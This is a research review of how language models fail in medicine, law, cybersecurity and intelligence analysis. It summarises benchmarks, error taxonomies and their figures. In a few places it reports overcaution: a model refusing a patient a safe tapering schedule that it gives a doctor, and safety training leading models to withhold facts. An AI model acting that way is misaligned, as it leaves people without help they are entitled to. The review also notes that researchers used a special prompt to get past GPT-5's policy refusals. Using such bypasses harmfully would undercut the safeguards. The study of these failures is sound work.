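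Safety training can also make a model withhold information it is able to provide. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) uses 60 clinical scenarios and scores answers separately for harmful statements and harmful omissions. In one scenario, a patient who has taken alprazolam for three years has ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping this sedative suddenly is dangerous. In all five graded answers, Claude Opus refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose, though it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription. When the question came from a psychiatrist treating such a patient, it gave a schedule all five times.

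The model evidently had the information, so training it on more pharmacology wouldn't help the patient. Llama 4, by contrast, did poorly regardless of who asked, so it may well have lacked the information. The benchmark counts both failures as omissions. In ErrorAtlas, the first might instead be classified as "inappropriate refusal".

People can reasonably disagree about whether the refusal was a failure. The benchmark's reference answer describes ten days as too short for a safe full reduction, and Gringras chose scenarios in which safety and helpfulness conflict. The scores also depend heavily on the scoring rules. One model found omission harm in 551 answers in a detailed evaluation, but a second model using simpler rules gave 477 of them a score of zero. Two doctors who used the simpler rules agreed with the second model about as well as with each other, so having people do the scoring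 wouldn't have solved the problem. Gringras blames the rules, which are lenient toward a refusal if it refers the patient to help.

### When an addition is not an error

If a specialist's report states that a tumour has a BRCA1 mutation, a model rewriting the report for the patient might add a sentence explaining what BRCA1 is. Asgari and colleagues' definition counts that sentence as a fabrication because the report doesn't contain it, even though it may be the most useful sentence for the patient.

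Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, ran into this problem at a cancer centre in Essen, Germany. A molecular tumour board is a group of specialists who use a tumour's genetics to recommend treatment, and its reports are too technical for most patients. Pakull and colleagues found that existing methods for marking errors treated every addition as an error, so they made a new list that asks what an error should be compared with:

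| Error type | Compared with the board's report | Compared with general medical knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Contradicts the report, such as a wrong diagnosis | Contradicts established knowledge, such as a wrong definition |
| Omission | Leaves out a relevant detail about the patient | Leaves out an explanation that the patient needs |
| Noise | Repeats details unnecessarily | Adds unrelated medical information |

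A fourth type, language errors, covers grammar and style. Under this list, including a correct and relevant explanation is not an error, but omitting it can be.

Reviewers can still catch dangerous additions under the new rule, provided that they know the medicine. Llama 3.3 wrote two reports for each of 25 cases, one from a prompt with no examples and one from a prompt that included an expert's writing as an example. Seven cancer doctors reviewed the reports. They found critical errors, meaning errors that could harm the patient, in five of the 25 reports written without an example and ten of the 25 written with one. The number rose partly because the model added drugs and clinical trials copied from the example to other patients' reports. With so few cases, the increase wasn't statistically significant.

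Simulated teaching cases allow even more invention. In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, investigators questioned a model about scripted cases, sometimes asking about things the script didn't cover. The model could then make up an answer, which evaluators counted as a problem only if it was medically unreasonable.

### Is medicine one field?

Studies use such different tasks and definitions that overall figures for medicine mean very little. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, didn't combine their results into one estimate, partly because the sources defined hallucination differently.

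Even studies of similar tasks can disagree about what counts as a failure. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on simulated patients' questions about their scan reports. It defines a hallucination as any finding, diagnosis or medical fact that isn't in the report. Taken literally, this definition would forbid the explanations that Pakull and colleagues require, although both studies concern patients trying to understand a technical document. The graders presumably didn't take it literally, since they judged 98% of answers about terminology accurate and comprehensive. For questions about how certain a diagnosis in the same reports was, the figure was 82%.

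Some failure categories make sense only for one procedure and would be of little use elsewhere in medicine, such as in psychiatry. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* covers reports on mechanical thrombectomy, in which doctors remove a clot from a blocked artery after a stroke. Of the hallucinations, 45% put the vessel on the wrong side and another 31% named the wrong vessel as reopened. Both would count as factual errors on a general list, but a hospital using that list wouldn't know to check left against right.

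A single tool can also need different rules for different tasks. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool that Taiwanese nurses use at the end of a shift. In testing, the model sometimes produced an average body temperature that nobody had recorded. The developers tightened the prompt and had nurses check every note, but still considered the risk unacceptable, so the tool now copies vital signs directly from the record. They kept the model for summarising findings from scans and examinations, where it seemed more reliable. A single safety score for the tool would have hidden this difference between tasks, and a single score for all of medicine would hide many more.

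## How do language models fail in law?

Courts expect lawyers to support their claims about the law with an authority, such as a statute, a court rule or an earlier judgment. Lists of language model failures in law therefore concentrate on the link between a claim and its source. Invented cases made the news in 2023, when a New York court penalised lawyers who had filed judgments that ChatGPT had made up. Researchers have since paid more attention to the misuse of real sources, which is harder to spot.

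### From invented cases to misread ones

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) distinguished three kinds of legal hallucination in *Large Legal Fictions*. A model can contradict the user's text, for example by misdescribing a judgment in a summary. It can depart from its training data, which a lawyer looking for a new argument might welcome. Or it can misstate the law. They tested only for misstatements of the law, by asking four models simple factual questions about randomly chosen US federal cases. The models hallucinated between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time, and they often accepted false assumptions in the questions.

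Legal publishers then promoted tools that search a database of real law before answering. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions to three of these tools. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it was correct but cited a source that didn't support it. For example, a misgrounded answer might correctly say that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cite *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. LexisNexis, one of the publishers, had advertised "hallucination-free" citations, but this was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

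Many of the mistakes came from misreading a real judgment. Westlaw's tool several times gave the opposite of what a court had decided. It also attributed to a court the position of the defendant, the company behind the online game Second Life. Another answer described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

These rates are now mainly of historical interest. Magesh and colleagues ran their tests in spring 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns lawyers that the results seem to concern older versions of the products.

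### Five faults from court filings

Invented cases haven't gone away, however. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, counted over 1,000 court filings with invented citations. They used court filings to define five citation faults and tested whether AI agents could find them in legal writing. They planted errors in half of 1,000 excerpts from US appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed, and added 300 model-written summaries of judgments, only 42 of which were right.

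| Fault | What is wrong | Share GPT-5 found | Share Claude Opus 4.8 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | There is no such case | 100% | 94% |
| Case name mismatch | The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| Incorrect page reference | The passage isn't on the cited page | 53% | 4% |
| Verbatim misquote | The exact words aren't in the judgment | 95% | 72% |
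| Content misrepresentation | The judgment doesn't support the claim | 83% | 66% |

GPT-5 found more of the errors but also raised more false alarms. Only 41% of the passages it flagged were real errors, compared with 76% for Claude. Results on page references were poor partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

The five faults come from court filings, but they aren't specific to law. The list would also work for a medical review if we replaced "judgment" with "journal article". People make these mistakes too. The agents found more than ten citation errors that the lawyers had made in the original briefs.

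The list also has no category for law that has changed. Suppose a brief cites a real judgment, describes it accurately and gives the right page, but a higher court has since overruled it. The citation has none of the five faults, but the argument that relies on it may be worthless.

Liu and colleagues also had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts. The share of citations with a non-existent case or a mismatched name fell from around 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. Newer models therefore don't always make fewer of these errors. OpenAI has released several more models since, so the current rate may be quite different.

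### Legal errors and agent errors

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, went into much more legal detail. Their benchmark tests agents on Chinese law and divides hallucinations into 27 types. Nineteen of these concern legal content and fall into four groups:

- Authority: the agent invents a source, misapplies a real one, confuses its rank or cites the wrong paragraph.
- Doctrine: the agent confuses legal concepts, misstates a rule or leaves out an exception that decides the case.
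- Procedural law: the agent gets the court, the deadline or the next step wrong, for example by allowing 10 days for a civil appeal instead of 15.
- Application: the agent invents or ignores facts, mixes up the parties or matches the facts to the wrong part of a rule.

The other eight types concern the agent's own reasoning, memory and use of tools. An agent might settle on a criminal charge before reading all the facts, forget a name from earlier in the conversation, or misread the date of a case in its search results. These types would make sense in any field.

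A single step can contain both a legal error and a process error. If an agent gives the wrong deadline because it misread a search result, Zhou and colleagues can record both. Recording both is more useful to an engineer than "wrong deadline" alone, because it suggests that the agent found the right law but misread it.

Among runs in which the agents chose the right answer, 68% contained at least one legal error and 37% contained at least one process error. An agent that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning may well get the next case wrong. But the true share of right answers with bad reasoning could be much lower than 68%, because a model judged the runs, and it agreed with legal experts on 87% of decisions. The more types of error a judge checks for, the more likely it is to wrongly flag a flawless run. If this judge wrongly flagged each of the 19 legal types 5% of the time, independently,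 it would find an error in 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%, of flawless runs.

The overall error rates are also higher than we should expect in ordinary use, because Zhou and colleagues kept multiple-choice and similar questions only if six other models failed them on all four attempts. Even the best system made at least one error in 89% of its runs.

Some error types tended to occur together. Zhou and colleagues measured this with "lift", which compares how often two types appear in the same run with how often they would if they were unrelated:

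lift = P(both types) / (P(first type) × P(second type))

Confusing the rank of legal sources and mixing up rival legal theories appeared together about seven times as often as expected by chance (a lift of 7.07). The two errors may have a common cause, or the judge may have given a single mistake both labels, in which case the list has more categories than necessary.

### Statutes and precedents in Japan

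How often a model invents its sources also depends on the kind of source. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, tested three models that are now old (GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus) on 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams. Each model answered every question under three conditions, for a total of 189 answers: with no help, with sample answers to earlier exam questions, and with sample answers plus the text of the relevant statutes.

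A law graduate then checked every mention of a statute or precedent in the answers. If a mention gave only a name or number, the graduate marked it as hallucinated when it didn't match the real source. If it also quoted the source, the graduate marked it as hallucinated when the quotation contradicted the original.

The models hallucinated 295 of 441 mentions of precedents (66.9%) but only 381 of 2,575 mentions of statutes (14.8%). A combined rate of 22% would overstate the rate for statutes and greatly understate it for precedents.

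The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a third of the answers came from prompts that included the relevant statutes, while no prompt included a matching set of precedents. But this can't explain most of the gap. Even if all 381 hallucinated statutes came from the other two-thirds of the answers, the rate there would be at most about 25%. A likelier explanation is that the articles of the main codes appear often in training data, while most judgments appear rarely.

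The exact percentages are less certain because only one person did the checking and o3 alone produced 80% of the hallucinations. A low hallucination rate also didn't mean good legal work. GPT-4o hallucinated only about 11% of its mentions, but it cited much less law than o3 and got the lowest marks from the legal experts who graded the essays, around 17 out of 100.

### Legal warrant

Checking that a source is real and says what the answer claims may still not be enough. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that a legal claim also fails if its source doesn't license that claim in the user's situation. They call this licence "warrant". A source warrants a claim if it meets five conditions:

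1. It exists.
2. It supports the claim.
3. It applies in the user's legal context.
4. It is current on the relevant date.
5. It has the status that the answer gives it.

Taranukhin and Shwartz write warrant as W(c, a, k), a relation between a claim c, an authority a and a context k. The authority's status matters because a statute, a dissenting judge's opinion and a government web page can all discuss the same point without having the same force. The context includes the jurisdiction (whose law applies), the court and the stage of the proceedings, so the same claim with the same citation can be right for one user and wrong for another.

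They apply this test only to "consequential" claims, meaning those that could change what the user does. A deadline is consequential, but a general remark that deadlines vary usually isn't.

They list eight ways an answer can fail. The last column below, which isn't theirs, gives the label someone might use for each failure on a general list.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Possible general label |
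|---|---|---|
| Existence | The case, statute or quotation doesn't exist | Fabrication |
| Attribution | A real source doesn't support the claim | Misattribution |
| Authority status | The answer presents a dissent, trial ruling or commentary as binding law | Misattribution |
| Jurisdiction | The answer uses law from the wrong place or court system | Misattribution |
| Temporality | The rule is obsolete, overruled or not yet in force | Outdated information |
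| Procedural posture | The answer ignores the stage of the case, the burden of proof or the remedy sought | Ignored context |
| False-premise compliance | The answer accepts the user's mistake about the law | Accepted false premise |
| Epistemic overreach | The answer is confident although the law is unsettled or key facts are missing | Overconfidence |

### The appeal deadline

Their main example is a user who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. The model answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). The rule is real and sets a 30-day deadline for ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party, as one is here.

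| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the cited rule exist? | Pass |
| Is it about the right topic? | Pass |
| Does it support the sentence that cites it? | Partial |
| Does it apply to this user's case? | Fail |
| Does it support the advice? | Fail |
| Was a plain "yes" the right kind of response? | Fail |

The top three checks would work for any answer with citations. The answer partly passes the third because the rule does contain a 30-day deadline for ordinary cases, which an automatic checker looking for a matching passage would find. The bottom three require someone to notice that the Department is a federal agency and to know that this changes the deadline. If the user had lost to a private company, the same answer with the same citation would have passed all six.

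Because of this error, a user who asks on day 40 would conclude that it was too late to appeal and might give up an appeal that was still open. Anyone who files within 30 days would still meet the 60-day deadline.

A test with an answer key would catch this error too, because the right answer is 60 days. But real users' questions come without an answer key, so an automatic check has to rely on the cited source and whatever else it can find.

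Taranukhin and Shwartz also count it as a failure when the model only tells the user to consult a lawyer. That answer contains nothing false, but it omits a deadline that the model could safely have given. Their preferred answer gives both deadlines, explains why the 60-day one applies and tells the user to confirm who the parties are.

They propose weighting errors by the harm they could do, much as the medical studies do. Each consequential claim gets a weight, and the score is the total weight of the failed claims divided by the total weight of all the claims. Suppose an answer makes two correct claims, each with a weight of 1, and states a deadline wrongly, with a weight of 3. One claim in three is wrong, but the weighted error is 3/5, or 60%.

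So far, they have tried their labels only in a small pilot. They wrote six prompts and, by hand, three answers to each: a standard answer with a real source, a broad refusal and a carefully qualified answer. They took 42 pairs of claims and sources from these 18 answers. They had designed every answer to pass the checks for a real and relevant source, and all of them did, but several failed on warrant. The pilot therefore shows that an answer can pass the general checks and still fail the legal ones. It doesn't show how often models give such answers, because no model wrote any of them.

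### Would general labels be enough?

Even if the deadline example holds, law may not need eight categories of its own. In the table of failure modes, most of them look like misattribution, outdated information or another general failure under a legal name. Magesh and colleagues' "misgrounded" label already covers sources from the wrong jurisdiction. The deadline example is also easy to describe as misattribution, because the answer cites a real rule for a claim that the rule doesn't support in this case.

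Broad labels are also easier to apply. Magesh and colleagues sorted answers into three outcomes (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated) and reached a kappa of 0.77 on a sample of 48. Taranukhin and Shwartz have no such figure yet for their labels. They accept that some of their dimensions may prove redundant and suggest merging any that are closely correlated.

The main drawback of a broad category such as misattribution is that it would not show how to fix each error. Suppose three answers are classed as misattributions. One cites a dissent as the court's decision, another cites a California ruling to a tenant in Canada, and the third overlooks an exception for federal agencies. Fixing the first requires data on the status of each source, the second a search limited to the right jurisdiction, and the third a check of the rule's conditions against the user's facts.

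The label "outdated information" can also mislead, because a judgment's age is a poor guide to whether it is still good law. An old precedent may still bind courts, and a higher court may have overruled one from last year. In one of Magesh and colleagues' examples, the LexisNexis tool stated a rule from *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* is the later case that overruled *Arturo D.* Checking the age of the cited source would not have caught the error, because the tool had cited the newer case.

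General labels can also hide differences in how hard errors are to detect. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, had a model write short claims about judgments of New York's highest court and then alter many of them. Seven models classified each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the judgment. On average, they recognised 96% of the contradictions in claims that reversed the outcome, but 86% in claims that swapped the majority's view with a dissent. A general list would probably put both under "contradicts the source". This is some evidence that authority status should have its own label, though the claims were artificial and the gap varied a lot between models.

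The models answered "supported" for 15.4% of the claims that the judgment didn't address, compared with 4.3% of the claims that it contradicted. Some of the mistakes on unaddressed claims are debatable. One judgment gave only the number of a traffic law, while the claim described the offence as leaving the scene of an accident. Demir and Canbaz counted "supported" as wrong because the description wasn't in the text, but a lawyer who knew the statute might well have accepted the claim.

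These failures don't require a completely separate list for law. A team could keep "misattribution" as the general label and add subtypes for status, jurisdiction and conditions. Lawyers would still have to write the rules for these subtypes, and the rules wouldn't cover every legal system. Zhou and colleagues warn that their list, made for Chinese law, may miss errors that arise where precedents bind later courts. Taranukhin and Shwartz likewise say that each legal system needs its own labels for the status of its sources.

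The extra detail also takes a lot of expert time. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 125 to 250 hours for a benchmark of 250 prompts. They suggest starting with 20 to 50 prompts, answers from several real systems and two annotators. They say their case would be weaker if the warrant labels rarely changed the verdict reached by simpler citation checks.

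## How do language models fail in cybersecurity?

Cybersecurity includes very different jobs, and researchers have studied how language models fail at three of them. An analyst reads reports about hackers and works out what they mean for an organisation. An investigator reconstructs a break-in from the traces left on computers. A security tester tries, with the owner's permission, to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Interpreting reports is mostly reading and judgement, while the other two jobs usually need an agent that takes many steps. The list of failures for interpreting reports has little in common with the lists for the other two jobs.

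### Interpreting threat reports

Reports about threats come from software makers, security companies, government agencies and online forums, and they often disagree or go out of date. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested eight general models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and seven security specialists on this material. They divide the work into four stages:

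- Contextualisation: matching raw observations, such as a suspicious internet address, to known threats.
- Attribution: working out who is behind the activity.
- Prediction: forecasting what the attackers will do next and how much harm they could cause.
- Mitigation: recommending a response, such as which software updates to install first.

Many of these tasks have no single right answer, so finding the failures was difficult. Meng and colleagues scored each answer by its similarity to a reference text, such as an official advisory, and sorted the answers into bands by score. People read a few answers in each band to learn which scores usually meant failure. A program then labelled the rest, except for borderline cases, which people judged.

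People drafted a list of categories from a small sample of failures, and a model applied it to the rest. People then read the failures the model had labelled "other" and added categories until they found nothing new. Four models then labelled every failure twice, seeing one another's labels before the second round. People settled the cases in which the models disagreed or changed their labels, less than 1.8% of the total.

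The result was fifteen subtypes in three classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | General models | Security specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The model treats things that appear together as connected | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| Contradictory knowledge | Sources conflict, and the model picks the wrong one or mixes them up | 35.9% | 26.4% |
| Constrained generalisation | The model expects a familiar pattern when the threat is new or unusual | 33.7% | 31.1% |

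The percentages are shares of all test cases, and one case can involve several failures. All three failures occurred in the analysis of the 2023 attacks on users of the file-transfer program MOVEit. The analysis first grouped the flaw in MOVEit with generic attacks on web servers. It then attributed the attacks to a group called Silence because of a program that appeared in early reports, although later evidence pointed only to another group, Cl0p. Finally, it treated the attacks as a typical ransomware case with one victim, and so failed to predict that the damage would spread through suppliers to organisations such as the BBC.

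The rates are less exact than they look. For the specialists, Meng and colleagues report spurious correlation in 11.6% of cases but one of its subtypes in 17.7%, and these can't both be shares of the same cases. They also checked their labels by comparing their total for each subtype with that of human annotators. The totals were close (for example, 25.1% against 23.1% for unfamiliar threats), but two annotators can reach the same totals while disagreeing about individual cases, so this is weaker evidence than a good kappa would be.

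Security training seems to have helped least with unfamiliar threats. One subtype of failure, the rigid use of memorised links such as "this tool means that group", was much more common among the specialist models (18.1%) than among the general models (2.9%). But several of the specialist models were much smaller, so their training may not explain the difference.

### Testing the causes

To test their explanation, Meng and colleagues changed details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the date of a report or the victim's industry. They then measured how often the answer stayed the same:

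consistency = altered versions with the original answer / all altered versions

If a model blames one group for an attack on a bank, but blames another when "bank" is changed to "hospital" and the technical evidence stays the same, it was probably relying on the victim's industry. Meng and colleagues also used the altered versions to correct such errors, by taking a weighted vote over the model's answers to them. This raised scores on every task, and by up to 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1 for recognising evidence planted to frame somebody else.

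The gain only modestly supports the three causes. The vote targeted all three classes at once, so the gain doesn't show which of them mattered, and voting over several versions may help whatever the cause. A report's date is also sometimes relevant. When reports conflict, Meng and colleagues themselves advise preferring the newer one unless its evidence is clearly weaker.

A second experiment separates the causes better. One remedy improved retrieval, for example by ranking recent and corroborated reports higher and attaching a date and source to each claim. The other added checks on the model's reasoning, such as asking whether the conclusion would change if the victim's industry did. For general models, four of the commonest subtypes responded as follows:

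| Subtype | No remedy | Better retrieval | Reasoning checks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new evidence conflict | 18% | 4% | 10% | 3% |
| Reports conflict | 25% | 7% | 15% | 4% |
| Background details mistaken for causes | 14% | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| Unfamiliar threat | 22% | 20% | 11% | 8% |

Better retrieval helped more with conflicts between sources, while reasoning checks helped more with the other two subtypes. We would expect this if the subtypes had at least partly different causes.

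### Are these failures specific to cybersecurity?

Meng and colleagues call the three classes specific to their field, but these could be familiar problems under new names. Spurious correlation looks like shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a clue that usually goes with the right answer instead of on the evidence for it. In every field, sources conflict and models do worse on unfamiliar data.

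Examples from other fields support this reply. The hospital summaries in Kyoto gave an old assessment score as the latest one, and some models in *Humanity's First Exam* gave the textbook answer to an altered riddle. Meng and colleagues also nearly concede the point when they write that models rely on surface associations in all three classes, and that the weaknesses are "inherent to the LLM architecture rather than just domain knowledge gaps".

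The reply is much more convincing for the three classes than for all fifteen subtypes. Annotators need to know the field to see that PlugX and Korplug are two names for the same malicious program, or that two severity scores come from different versions of a scale. Attackers also deliberately reuse old infrastructure and plant false clues, whereas the publisher of an outdated clinical guideline isn't normally trying to deceive doctors. But government intelligence analysts face deception too, so even this problem isn't unique to cybersecurity.

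Meng and colleagues list one subtype under contradictory knowledge, but it seems to belong in a different class. In this subtype, a model's safety training leads it to withhold a fact, such as that attackers are already exploiting a flaw. This closely resembles the withheld dosing schedule in IatroBench. The subtype affected 12.5% of cases for general models and 2.4% for specialist models.

Researchers can also study the same job and describe its failures in almost entirely general terms. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CyberThreat-Eval*, took their tasks from the daily work of analysts at Microsoft. They found four main problems:

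- The models accepted too many articles as worth analysing. Working from short descriptions, GPT-4o kept 99% of the relevant articles, but only 36% of the articles it kept were relevant.
- Their profiles of attackers were often accurate but too thin to use.
- They invented or misread technical details. In one example, a model reported the identifier of a code revision as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file.
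- They chose the wrong entries from a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Only 28% of GPT-4o's choices were right.

Only the last of these clearly needs its own category for security. The exact rates are dated, because the models were GPT-4o, o3-mini and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with extra security training. That training raised the relevance of GPT-4o's attacker profiles from 1.5 to 4.0 out of 5, but its accuracy in choosing techniques fell from 28% to 24%.

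A thin profile is an omission, and none of the fifteen subtypes covers omissions. Meng and colleagues may have missed them because they used similarity to a reference text to find failures. In a pilot test by Chen and colleagues, an automatic score of this general kind ranked a sparse summary above a detailed one that analysts preferred. So a list of security failures that doesn't include omissions is poor evidence that models don't leave things out in security work.

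### Investigating incidents

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested 11 models on 25 incidents from sites that train junior analysts. Each incident came with evidence, such as recorded network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory, and with several questions, 229 in all. An agent ran forensic tools on the evidence and answered the questions one at a time. It could fail by giving a wrong answer, giving up, or running out of turns. Five of the models show how much the mix varied:

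| Model | Wrong answer | Gave up | Ran out of turns | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1% | 8.3% | 62.9% | 94.3% |
| o3-mini | 58.1% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 25.8% | 0.4% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5 | 14.9% | 0.4% | 3.9% | 19.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 1.6% | 5.2% | 18.3% |

Jajodia and colleagues then looked for the reasons behind these failures and found five:

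- Wrong commands: the model uses a tool incorrectly, and the investigation stalls.
- Infinite loop: it keeps repeating nearly the same command.
- Hallucination: it makes up an answer without evidence.
- Shallow investigation: it settles for an obvious clue. Weaker models looking for an intruder sometimes just picked the address that had sent the most data.
- Question dependency: it fails one question and so can't answer later ones that build on it.

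Infinite loops were the main reason for failure in all three Llama models but weren't among the top three reasons for any other model. For GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which now have stronger successors, the only main reasons listed are question dependency and wrong commands. The mix of failures can therefore change a lot between generations of models within a single field.

Question dependency also makes whole investigations much harder than single questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about 82% of questions correctly but got every question right in only 8 of the 25 incidents. Incidents average about nine questions, so if mistakes were independent, we'd expect about four perfect results (0.82⁹ ≈ 17%). The actual number is higher, probably in part because mistakes cluster when one failure causes the next.

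None of the five reasons mentions security, partly because of how Jajodia and colleagues built the test. They wanted to test reasoning from the evidence, so they removed questions that required outside knowledge, such as the name of a ransomware family. This also removed many chances for models to fail through ignorance of the field. GPT-5 blocked some tasks as policy violations, but the researchers used a special prompt to get around this, so the failure rates don't include those refusals.

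### Authorised security testing

In penetration testing, a security tester may need to explore a system, find a weakness, and then use what that reveals to reach another part, so the work suits a study of long tasks. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 traces of failed attempts, 40 from each of five agent systems. Two researchers coded the traces separately, then settled their disagreements, and found two broad kinds of failure.

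In 42% of the failures, the agent had the right idea but couldn't carry it out because it lacked a tool, used the wrong syntax, misread the output or didn't know a necessary fact. Better tools and documentation can fix these capability gaps. When Deng and colleagues added the missing documentation to one system, it completed 38% of a set of short tasks, up from 27%.

In the other 58%, the agent had adequate tools but managed the task poorly. It forgot a password it had found earlier (18% of all failures), committed to one approach before exploring enough (16%), kept gathering information without acting on it (12%), or completed the separate stages without connecting them (12%). Deng and colleagues think these failures all happen because agents can't judge how hard a path will be while they are on it. They gave agents a running estimate of difficulty based on the steps remaining, the strength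 of the evidence, the amount of text already in the model's working memory, and past success on the same path. The rate of these failures fell from 58% to 27%, while the rate of capability gaps didn't change.

The share of each kind of failure depended heavily on the length of the task. On web security puzzles that usually took one to three steps, 68% of failures were the kind that better tools fix. On a simulated company network that took five to ten steps, 79% were the kind that persists even with better tools.

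The mix of failures changes on longer tasks because some failures depend on earlier steps. An agent can't forget an earlier finding in a one-step task or waste 20 steps on a dead end in a two-step task. More steps also give an agent more chances to fail, but that alone wouldn't change the mix. If every step carried the same small risk of a mistyped command and of a bad plan, both would become more common on long tasks in the same proportion.

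However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the tasks also differed in subject and tools. The short tasks were puzzles about websites, while the long ones involved five connected Windows computers. A cleaner test would vary the number of steps while keeping the type of target the same.

### Nine causes in failed tests

The most detailed list of these failures comes from Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Agent*. They ran three agent systems, each with GPT-4.1 and with GPT-5.1, three times on each of 20 tasks, for 360 runs in total. Each task named a publicly known flaw and required proof of success, such as the contents of a particular file. The systems reported 132 successes, but people checked the traces and found that only 69 met the criteria. In the other 63, the systems had misread weak evidence, guessed the answer or reached it in an invalid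 way.

Two of the researchers labelled the 291 failed runs with nine causes, grouped into four failure modes. A run could have several causes.

| Failure mode | Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and grounding | Linked the flaw to the wrong part of the target | 42.6% |
| | Couldn't turn knowledge of the flaw into a working procedure | 80.8% |
| Planning and path control | Drifted onto an irrelevant path | 56.0% |
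| | Repeated a failed action in the same run | 66.7% |
| | Repeated a failed approach in a later run | 35.7% |
| Execution and tool use | Used a suitable tool incorrectly | 39.9% |
| | Assumed that missing software or files were available | 56.4% |
| Evidence and verification | Made progress but didn't produce the required proof | 7.9% |
| | Treated weak evidence as success | 49.8% |

The average kappa for all the failed runs was 0.65, which is reasonable for such detailed labels. Agreement was lower on some important labels. In an initial sample of 60 runs, kappa was only 0.59 for the most common cause, failing to construct a working procedure. Counting a mistake repeated in a later run as a failure is also debatable, since the runs were independent and an agent that keeps no memory between runs can't learn from earlier ones.

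Yu and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly struggled to apply their knowledge, rather than simply lacking it. In an earlier study, *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025) used 50 puzzles from security competitions and had a judge model choose reasons for failure from 21 ready-made categories. The judge most often chose gaps in knowledge or expertise. The difference may be due to the tasks, because telling an agent which flaw to look for gives it some of the knowledge it needs. The two studies also tested different models.

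### Task length and field

Most of the nine causes would make sense for any agent that uses tools. Zhou and colleagues listed similar process errors for agents working on Chinese law, and Deng and colleagues note that agents face similar limits in software engineering and web navigation. An agent's failures on a long legal task may therefore resemble those on a long security test more than those on a short legal question.

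Most of the medical studies described earlier looked at a single answer or summary, while the studies of investigation and security testing followed agents through many steps. This difference in task length would partly explain why omissions stand out in the medical lists of failures, and loops and dead ends in the cybersecurity lists.

The software around the model also affects which failures occur. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on the same 20 tasks with different agent systems, and found that agents drifted onto an irrelevant path in 22% of failed runs with PentestAgent and 88% with EnIGMA. A fair comparison between medicine and cybersecurity would need short and long tasks in both fields, and the same agent software for all of them.

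## How do language models fail in intelligence analysis?

Intelligence analysts tell governments what is probably happening in places where nobody can simply go and look. For example, an analyst might have to judge whether troops near a border are preparing to invade or only training, based on week-old satellite pictures, one intercepted phone call and an informant who may be lying. The government needs an answer right away, but the truth may not come out for months, if ever.

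Researchers in medicine, law and security testing could usually check a model's output against a source such as a transcript, a court ruling or the contents of a file. Failures are harder to identify in intelligence analysis because there is often nothing comparable to check a judgment against at the time. US agencies therefore assess analysis largely by how the analyst reached and presented it, and they have published their standards for doing so.

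### The nine standards of Directive 203

The standards grew out of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the US National Intelligence University (NIU), that estimate was one of several that used terms for confidence without explaining them. In 2004 Congress required agencies to evaluate the quality of their analysis, and in 2007 the standards became Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the current version, *ICD 203, Analytic Standards*, in 2015 and has made minor amendments since.

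The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine standards of "tradecraft", or working method. The directive doesn't list failures, so the second and third columns below are inferences from it.

| Standard | Failure it implies | What a reviewer needs to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the quality of sources | Treats a weak, old or possibly planted report as solid | The original reports |
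| 2. Express uncertainty properly | Misstates how likely something is, or how good the evidence is | The analysis and the original reports |
| 3. Separate information from assumptions and judgments | Presents a guess as something a source reported | The original reports |
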